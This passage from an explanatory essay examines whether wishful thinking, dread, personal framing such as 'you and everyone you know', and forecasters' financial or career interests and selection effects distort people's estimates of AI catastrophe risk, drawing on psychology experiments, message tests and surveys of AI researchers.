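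Four online experiments replaced the shock with money. Some also used harder tasks, such as judging whether a screen of 100 dots had more red or blue dots.

| Experiment | Participants | What participants could lose | Accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Comfort (an electric shock) | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | £0.10 or £5 | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | £1 | 4 points |
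| 4 | 407 | £1 | 8 points |
| 5, money described as a loss | 300 | £0.50 | 14 points |
| 5, money described as a gain | 300 | The chance to gain £0.50 | −5 points |

In the experiments that included trials without a threat, accuracy on those trials fell between the figures for harmless and threatening patterns, and there was little sign that anxiety reduced accuracy overall. This suggests that the bias didn't arise simply because anxiety made people careless. If it had, people would have been more accurate without a threat than on average across harmless and threatening patterns. The bias also didn't depend on a mistaken belief that the answer controlled the loss, since the 81% of participants who correctly said afterwards that it didn't were about as biased as the rest.

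The shift was larger when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2 points for the clearest patterns and 8 points for the least clear. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect on the bias, and larger payments for accuracy mostly failed to reduce it. This counts against the idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong, which is the reason to expect more distortion when a person has little influence. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. If they are right, the vague evidence about AI leaves more room for wishful thinking than a citizen's lack of influence does.

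The last row of the table suggests that hope and fear do not affect beliefs equally. When participants could only gain money, the bias was slightly reversed. Some may have been hedging, since anyone who correctly reported a losing pattern would still collect the accuracy payment. The reversal largely disappeared among people who said they enjoyed taking risks. If these results carry over to AI, dread of a catastrophe would distort forecasts more than hope of new medicines would.

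The gaps in accuracy also look larger than the change in belief behind them. When participants in the shock experiment reported how confident they were, on average they put the probability that they had seen the threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%.

### Coming to believe one's own case

People can also have a practical reason to hold a belief, such as having to defend it in public. International debating competitions are a good way to test whether this affects what people believe. The organisers assign sides at random, so a difference in belief between the two sides can't come from debaters choosing the side they already favoured. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that experienced debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, and that the debaters became more confident in their own position. An earlier version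 of the paper (2019) reports that attitudes moved too, and that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side.

The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. The shift began before the debate, so a good performance or attachment to teammates who had just won can't fully explain it. Debaters prepare a case by looking for points that support it, which leaves them with a biased sample of the evidence.

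This process can push people towards pessimism as easily as optimism. A person assigned to argue that AI will destroy humanity should come to believe it more, just as her opponent comes to believe it less. The debaters argued their assigned positions for only one debate, whereas someone who takes a public position on AI may defend it for years, which might shift her beliefs more. However, she chose her position, perhaps because the evidence had already convinced her.

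### Optimism about one's own life

The best-known evidence for hopeful beliefs concerns personal misfortunes. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Many later studies found the same pattern. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a review of 27 samples, found that the bias was greater for events people felt they could control.

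Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this method can make perfectly accurate people look optimistic. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a disease and that everyone already knows who they are. The average risk is 5%. Asked to compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 95 healthy people might answer −1, because their risk is slightly lower. The other five would answer +3, the highest score available, although their risk is 20 times the average. The group's mean score is then

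(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. Small samples make the problem worse, since a sample of 20 would miss all five of the unlucky people more than a third of the time.

A similar dispute surrounds the claim that people learn more from good news than from bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the true rate was lower than they had expected. But an unbiased person can do the same. Suppose a woman's healthy habits halve her odds of an illness. If she thinks the average risk is 40% and learns that it is 30%, her estimate of her own risk falls 7.4 points, from 25% to 17.6%. If she had thought the average was 20%, also ten points off, her estimate would rise only 6.5 points, from 11.1%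 to 17.6%. Engelmann and colleagues also cite work by Jason Burton and others, who found lopsided updating for events that were neither good nor bad, which wishful thinking can't explain.

These criticisms show that the usual methods can't establish that people are generally optimistic about their lives, though people may still be. One study avoided asking people to compare themselves with others. It compared the beliefs of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal illness, with their medical risk. They were too optimistic before testing and often reluctant to take the test. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that nobody had varied how much these people had to gain from hope, so it is uncertain whether hope caused the error.

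Even if the bias is as common as Weinstein thought, much of it is people's belief that they will be exceptions. A smoker can believe that smoking kills many people and still expect it not to kill him. Nobody can consistently expect to survive human extinction, so a person who wants to feel safe from it has to lower her estimate of the chance that it happens at all. If the catastrophe would leave survivors, she can hope to be one of them without changing her estimate.

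### When fear makes a danger seem larger

Dread can give people a motive to deny a danger, but it can also lead them to overestimate it. Psychologists call judging a risk by how one feels about it the "affect heuristic". In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a newspaper-style account of one person's death gave higher estimates of how often people die from other causes, including unrelated ones.

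Feelings about a technology can also make it seem safer. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported in 2000 that telling people about the large benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, led them to judge it less risky, though they had learned nothing new about the risk. Judging AI this way could be badly misleading, because its benefits and risk may rise together. A system capable enough to discover new medicines may also be more dangerous than one that can't.

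In an experiment soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some of their 973 American participants to feel afraid and others to feel angry. The frightened group gave higher estimates of risk than the angry group. On average, participants put their own chance of being injured in a terrorist attack in the following year at about 21%, and the average American's at about 48%. If 21% of Americans had been injured, that would have been about 60 million people. Participants therefore greatly overestimated the danger, but still thought they were safer than others.

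Fear can distort a decision even when the person has the probability right. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants knew the chance of a painful electric shock, but the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the possible harm was losing $20 instead, the figures were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this insensitivity to the chance of a feared outcome "probability neglect". Similarly, a frightened person might support the same AI policy whether she put the risk of extinction at 1% or 30%. A 1% risk may justify great sacrifices, but a 30% risk should justify greater ones.

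Some people expect the worst so that a bad outcome won't disappoint them, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who reported this habit tended to show less wishful thinking, though the link was weak. Defensive pessimism gives a person who badly wants AI to go well a motive to predict that it won't.

Research on reminders of death gives weaker evidence that fear affects what people expect to happen. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death defend their culture's values more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about dying more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of a critical one. When 17 laboratories repeated the study with 1,550 people, they did not find the effect. Defenders of the theory dispute the team's analysis. Even if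 they are right, the experiment measured loyalty to a country, so it can't show that thinking about death changes how likely people think a catastrophe is.

### From eight seconds to several decades

The wait in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments lasted no more than eight seconds, while forecasts about AI often run to 2100. People who seldom think about a danger feel little distress about it now, so they gain little by denying it, but denial could give someone who follows the subject every day years of relief. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether the length of the wait matters, and whether wishful thinking fades when people can pay to prevent the bad outcome.

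Their participants also had to identify something they had already seen, whereas a forecast about AI depends on which arguments a person reads, whom she trusts and when she stops looking. Her wishes can influence each of these choices, which might make the bias larger than in the laboratory. Her life is also worth far more than £5, but a loss 50 times larger made little difference in the experiments, so they give no reason to expect the bias to grow in proportion to the stakes.

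A shift of 4 points would matter to someone choosing between forecasts of 2% and 6%, but it would explain very little of the gap between people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and those who put it at 60% or more. The bias also varied in direction, with most participants leaning towards the harmless answer and some towards the threatening one. A participant's bias in one half of the trials predicted her bias in the other half fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.5. Two people who dread an AI catastrophe equally could therefore misjudge its probability in opposite directions.

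## Does presenting AI as a danger to the reader change how people judge it?

People's hopes and fears can slightly bias their forecasts, and a campaigner can deliberately stir those feelings by telling people that AI might kill them. This is self-relevant framing, which presents a risk in terms of what it would do to the reader and those close to them. Experiments show that stories about AI and extinction make people rate the danger a little higher, and that reminders of the distant future make extinction seem much worse to them. There is far less evidence on whether the prospect of their own death affects people's judgement.

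### From the year 30,000 to "you and everyone you know"

In the early 2020s, introductions to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often began with the idea that extinction would be terrible mainly because so many future people might otherwise live. Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, called this focus on future generations an unnecessary distraction. He thought it enough to claim that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that pandemics had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Although he gave people alive today more weight than distant generations, he worked full-time on AI safety.

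Nanda argued that each extra premise can lose more listeners. Suppose 70% of an audience would accept the claim about AI, and 70% of those would also accept that people in the distant future matter as much as we do. A speaker who needs both premises would convince 49% of the audience.

Two months later, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) offered what he called a deliberately inflammatory version. He wrote that for anyone under about 50, badly designed AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He cited Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when a reader aged 49 would be 79. Those are estimates of when such AI will arrive, so the reader would still need to know how likely it was to kill her. Alexander wanted people to argue about that likelihood rather than about whether they could influence the year 30,000.

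The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is starker. "Everyone" includes the reader, and the title omits Alexander's "might". But the title is a conditional, so someone who accepts it and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI should put the risk of extinction from it at 50%.

### What the personal framing leaves out

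In a reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill argued that it is safer to promote one's goals than the means to them. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help someone who was trying to spare animals. Similarly, a person who takes up AI safety to save her own life may learn that a well-behaved AI could prolong it enormously. She might then decide that the gamble is worth taking and want AI sooner, even if her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

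MacAskill also worried about what these recruits would do if AI progress slowed and their own lives were in less danger. Nanda admitted that his pitch had a similar weakness, because people who learn only that AI and pandemics are dangerous may not learn how to look for the next problem.

Alexander responded to such worries by arguing that people should almost always do the same work whether they care about the living or the distant future. To find an exception, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. Someone who also counts future generations would choose the chance to prevent the war. MacAskill doubted that the two concerns lead to the same work, and thought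 any such agreement would be too fragile to rely on.

They also disagreed about which appeal works. MacAskill cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better with the educated public than "existential risk". One of the three most popular messages warned of the odds that "your children or grandchildren" would face such a threat. That appeal is personal but not selfish, so it doesn't clearly support either side.

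### Danger to others and danger to oneself

News of a danger can convince a person that it is widespread without making her feel less safe. In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook tested this idea, which they called the impersonal impact hypothesis, in three studies. They found that people judge risks to society and risks to themselves separately, and that media reports mainly affect their judgements of risks to society.

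People can reasonably raise their estimate of a general risk without raising their estimate of their own risk by much. A report of burglaries in another city is evidence about crime in the country but only weak evidence about crime on the reader's own street. Across a population, though, estimates of personal risk have to be consistent with the general risk. If 300 of every 1,000 workers are going to lose their jobs, accurate estimates of personal risk must average 30%. If everyone accepts that figure but almost everyone expects to keep their own job, some of them are wrong, as in the studies of unrealistic optimism.

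Recent polls on AI and jobs look at first like an example. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, collected several of these polls alongside a survey by the foundation.

| Survey | People asked | What they believed or worried about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Americans | AI will permanently put too many people out of work | 71% |
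| Seismic, June 2025 | About 2,000 people in each of five countries | AI's effect on jobs and employment | 57% |
| Seismic, June 2025 | Students | They will struggle to find work in a world with AI | 60% |
| Pew, February 2025 | More than 5,200 American workers | AI will mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run | 32% |

The gap between 71% and 32% does not measure Tyler and Cook's effect, because the two polls asked different questions. Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans what concerned them, while Pew asked workers what they expected, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The students also don't fit the pattern, because they worried about their own prospects at least as much as the general public worried about jobs. To measure the gap properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions in matching words.

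For extinction, estimates of the risk to society and the risk to oneself can't differ so easily. A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone while she would otherwise still be alive must give at least a 5% chance that AI will kill her. The words "including you" therefore give her no new evidence. If she has been thinking of extinction as a problem for society, they may make her notice that her estimate already implied a risk to herself. That could justifiably change how much she cares about the risk, but it is no reason to raise her estimate.

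### What messages about AI have changed

The best experiments on AI messages tested a different claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

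The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Even these modest figures are hard to translate into a change in credence. The capability question asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person could raise her answer because she had learned what AI might be able to do, while still thinking it would never do it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question combined different things, and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The effects they report for existential risk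 in the article itself come from the capability question.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential disaster, whatever they had read.

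These results concern individual readers soon after they had seen a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are often what the distraction complaint is about. Swoboda and colleagues' formal version of the argument assumes that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and turns legislators towards future systems. None of these premises concerns how worried readers are. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

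Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they think warnings such as "everyone dies" have failed to produce that demand. To find out what would move people to act, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

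They explain this partly by the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. People know what it is to lose a job or fear for a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Their own results don't fit this explanation very well, because a concrete threat to somebody seems to have mattered more than a threat to the respondent. Respondents aged 65 and over, many of whom would have no job to lose, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the messages about children second. In focus groups, people who feared for their own jobs seldom saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

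They also cite terror management theory, for which the evidence is disputed, to suggest that people push away reminders of death. A more mundane explanation is that people doubt they can do anything, so someone who believes that AI may well kill her can still see little point in signing a petition. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans who could reduce the risk of extinction from any cause. Governments averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale and ordinary citizens 3.0.

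Coleman and colleagues also found that a message can change people's answer to one question without changing their answer to a closely related one. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. It was 9.5% among participants who first considered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, a comparison that highlighted how much worse extinction would be. Yet when choosing between spending on extinction risks and on problems such as healthcare and homelessness, these participants gave extinction no more priority than the other participants did.

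Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues isolated the effect of personal wording, because the headlines and the 18 messages differed in the kind of danger they described. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the self-reference effect operates in messages about AI.

### Losing most of humanity or all of it

Alexander's appeal directs attention to the deaths of people now alive, which most people seem to focus on anyway. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone who thinks extinction is bad will rank these the same way, but Parfit, who devised the original version, was interested in how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If only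 the deaths matter, going from no deaths to 80% is four times as bad as going from 80% to 100%, but the second step is worse if the loss of humanity's whole future matters more.

Participants who gave the expected order then said which gap was greater. Some read the plain question, and others read a version with one feature changed. The table shows how many of them thought the gap between 80% and 100% was greater. Schubert and colleagues call this finding extinction "uniquely bad".

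| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| With a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity will have a very long and far happier future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
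| The catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |

The reminder alone roughly doubled the share, even though participants could have worked out for themselves that people can recover from the loss of 80% of the population but not from extinction. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally overlook the future because they are thinking of the victims. The results for zebras and sterilisation support this, since more people thought about what would be lost afterwards when there were fewer human deaths to dwell on, although the effect of sterilisation in the American sample fell just short of significance.

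The 77% figure is weaker evidence of what people value. Those participants had to assume a future free of war, crime and sadness, and they were told that extinction would also make all human knowledge and culture disappear. In another of the studies, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

The experiments concern how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is, and a framing can change people's judgement of how bad it would be without misleading them. A reader who thinks only of her own death has even less reason to separate a catastrophe that kills 80% of people from one that kills everyone, because her chance of dying is 80% in the first and 100% in the second. The personal framing therefore makes AI catastrophe vivid but hides most of what distinguishes extinction from a catastrophe that some people survive. This matters little to Nanda, who said he cared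 less about the distinction than longtermists do, but it matters a great deal to somebody choosing between a policy against extinction and one against smaller disasters.

### Does personal relevance sharpen thought?

Classic research on persuasion found that a personal stake can make people think more clearly. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a comprehensive exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. Some heard that it could begin the following year, and others that it would begin in ten years, long after they had left. The students then heard either strong or weak arguments for the exam, supposedly from either a commission on higher education or a class of schoolchildren.

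The students who would have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would not were influenced more by who had made them. Petty and Cacioppo explained that weighing arguments takes effort, and people make more of that effort when the conclusion affects them. When it doesn't, they can save effort by trusting an expert.

This experiment also brought an event forward into the listener's own life, so its manipulation closely resembles the change from the year 30,000 to "you and everyone you know". If the result also holds for AI risk, a reader who thinks of AI as her own problem should pay less attention to a Nobel laureate's being worried and more to his reasons. That would be an improvement if she can judge those reasons. Many arguments about AI are technical, and a reader who can't follow them may do better to rely on experts, however much she has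 at stake.

In a 1989 meta-analysis of this research, Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly found that the effect of involvement depended on the kind of involvement. When a message concerned something that would affect people's own goals, like the examination, involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments than uninvolved people were. They were also less persuaded by weak ones, though that result was less reliable. When a message touched on people's values, more involved people were less persuaded by it.

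AI can matter to people because it affects their own future and because it bears on their values. A programmer may want to know whether she will have a job, or be alive, in twenty years, and she may also believe deeply in technological progress. MacAskill noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk, which they associated with "tech bros" or doomsday cults. Telling such people that AI could kill them may motivate them to examine the argument, but it may equally sound like a demand to side with people they dislike.

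The students were also judging whether a policy was a good idea, not how probable something was. The wishful thinking and dread described in the previous section can distort a forecast, and extra effort doesn't reliably remove them.

An experiment could test whether personal wording makes people think more carefully or only frightens them by varying both the wording and the quality of the argument. Half the participants would read that AI might kill them and their families, and half that it might kill people in general, with the same probability and dates. Within each half, some would read a good argument for the danger and others a bad one. If personal relevance makes people think more carefully, the personal wording should raise risk estimates among those who read the good argument and lower them among those who read the bad one. If it only frightens people, it should raise estimates in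 both groups.

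## Do forecasts about AI reflect the interests of those who make them?

People whose forecasts of AI catastrophe reach the public may have fortunes, careers or reputations at stake, whereas participants in experiments on wishful thinking usually have only a few pounds at stake. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of believing what suits it, but researchers who test the simplest versions of these accusations find little support for them. Much of the match between people's forecasts and their interests could instead come from who chooses to work on AI, and some of it is ordinary disagreement about how fast the technology will improve.

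### What each side could gain

Money is the most obvious interest. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Fortune reported that its seven co-founders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly. Delay also costs AI companies revenue. According to an analysis Willison (2026) posted, they recover much of the cost of training a leading model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

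It is harder to say which forecast this money favours. A founder may keep regulators away by saying that AI is safe, but saying that it could end the world also tells investors that his product is immensely powerful. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, felt he had to deny that the industry's fears were "a marketing stunt". Fortune also reported that Anthropic's list of risks for investors includes the end of humanity. The list is weak evidence of what the company believes, since companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

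Researchers can also want the satisfaction and credit of making a better model. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder.

Developers also face psychological pressures unrelated to shares or credit. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a passage from Andrew Critch's 2018 draft of a research agenda on AI and human survival, describes how developers might overestimate their control over a system, grow fond of it through long exposure, or persist with a flawed design because they have already spent so much on it. Critch cites a review of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and another of 208 on the effect of exposure, but in none of those experiments did people judge whether a machine they had built might kill everyone.

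Critch cut the passage because a prospective co-author thought AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with the psychology. He recalls that academics at the time would hardly acknowledge the risk of extinction from AI because they feared looking weird. This concern for status gave them a reason to keep quiet about the risk.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Some study the danger for a living and would lose income and standing if it turned out to be imaginary. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has received grants from organisations that consider the danger serious. Believing in the danger can also give a person's life meaning. A mathematician who already has a good salary, enjoyable work and respect may still want to matter on a cosmic scale, and helping to save humanity would give her that.

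In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen described the campaign for AI regulation as an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought alcohol did harm, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen's Baptists are the people who spread a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. In his essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, he compares AI regulation with the American banking reform of 2010, which he says the big banks captured and used to grow larger. He accepts that Baptists can be sincere and even right, and that their arguments need an answer whatever their motives. Andreessen also has a financial interest, because regulation could reduce the value of the technology companies his firm invests in.

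Someone can also hope that AI will lengthen her life or the lives of people she loves, which Bostrom has weighed against the risk in a formal model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often speaks of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that was then 50% fatal. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that a new treatment made it 95% curable within four years. Amodei says this is why he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. According to Fortune (2025), Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and others have accused Amodei of wanting to control the whole industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". His father's death gives him a reason to want powerful AI soon, but he also has a reason to stress the danger, since his company has a reputation for caution, and either message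 could raise the value of his shares.

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to see from outside. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported Coxon's impression that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Staff who trust their own company more than its rivals can easily conclude that it should develop advanced AI first. Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If so, loyalty or caution affects their public statements more than their beliefs.

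Forecasters have so many interests that a critic can find a motive for almost any forecast after hearing it. To test a charge of bias, one has to predict the bias's effects in advance, such as which people would give the earliest dates.

### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed a precise version of the charge that forecasts reflect self-interest. His Maes–Garreau law states that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to Kelly, nobody kept her data.

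In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gap between AI's predicted arrival and the predictor's expected death were equally likely to be anything up to thirty years in either direction, about 17% would fall within five years by chance, so the excess is small.

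AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* ran a different test on a later version of the same data, measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, so the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

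These tests count against one form of wishful thinking but leave others open. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, but copying one's mind might, so hope could still explain the dates Maes collected. A looser version of the law, that people expect AI within their lifetimes, is much harder to test because an unbiased forecast can look the same. If AI were twenty years away, almost every forty-year-old who knew this would expect to see it. AI Impacts suggests checking instead whether people who think AI will be good for the world expect it sooner.

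Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different suspicion, that researchers favour dates near enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that they may retire before anyone can prove them wrong. Of the 95 predictions in their main analysis, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. This explanation doesn't fit the most alarming recent forecasts, such as the one in Coxon's resignation post, because they run only to the end of the decade, when most of the people who make them will still be working.

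The same paper reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this finding came from a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by field.

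| Field of the person making the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers, who try to build machines with the full range of human abilities, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect success in 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Even if the difference is real, it could have several causes. For example, AGI researchers may know more about the problem, they may want to believe that their work will soon succeed, or people who think that AGI is a century away may choose another career.

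### Who joins the field and who answers surveys

Career choice can skew forecasts of AI risk as well as timing, because people who think AI matters more than anything else are more likely to work on it and to publish forecasts about it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, calls this selection effect a worse problem than forecasters' supposed preference for convenient dates.

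The effect can be large even when everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 graduates read the same arguments and each estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the more worried ones are more likely to take a job in AI safety.

| Estimate of the risk | Graduates | Share who join the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The average estimate is 4.8% among all the graduates and 27% among the 68 who join the field. The averages differ even though nobody has changed her mind and no funder has rewarded anyone for exaggerating. An outsider who asked only the people in the field would get an average more than five times that of everyone who had considered the arguments.

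The 4.8% may still be wrong, because the worried graduates may have understood the arguments better. But the agreement among the 68 is weak evidence. Thirty people who joined because they already put the risk at 50% don't confirm that figure by still believing it, though something they learn on the job might confirm it.

Selection also affects how worried the staff of AI companies are, in both directions. Researchers who consider the work reckless may refuse to join or may resign, which makes the remaining staff less worried on average. Others join because they are worried, and Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously was part of its appeal to Coxon.

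Surveying AI researchers in general, as AI Impacts does, is one way to reduce the problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a round of the survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals took part. Half of those who answered the question put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Critics objected to the survey's funding, questions and sample.

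Critics object that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both linked to a movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think. Her reply doesn't rule out an unconscious influence on the survey's questions, but the critics haven't shown that there was one.

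Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. He declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. Both have a point about what the 5% means, since someone can estimate the risk of extinction without having worked out how AI would cause it. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis.

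Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part in the survey. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, and she suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to make their voices heard. She also criticised the omission of two conferences on AI ethics. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up half of the respondents even if they were only a third of those invited. That bias would matter, but thousands of the invited researchers would still see a substantial risk of disaster.

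The critics have interests as well. Van Erven complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems, and researchers who study those problems also need attention and grants. Since both sides have something to gain, randomly assigning respondents different wordings would be a better way to find out whether the questions inflate the answers.

### A tournament with prizes for accuracy

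The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give people with opposing opinions a reason to be accurate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who co-wrote an account of it with the institute. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* described the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good shared estimates. In most categories of risk, however, the two groups did not converge.

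The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The gap could reflect the experts' interest in making their subjects seem important. It could equally arise because superforecasters built their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, where predicting dramatic change is usually a mistake. Neither explanation shows why argument and prize money failed to bring the groups closer. But no prize could directly reward accuracy about 2100 soon enough to matter to most participants, so they could keep a biased belief about extinction with little consequence.

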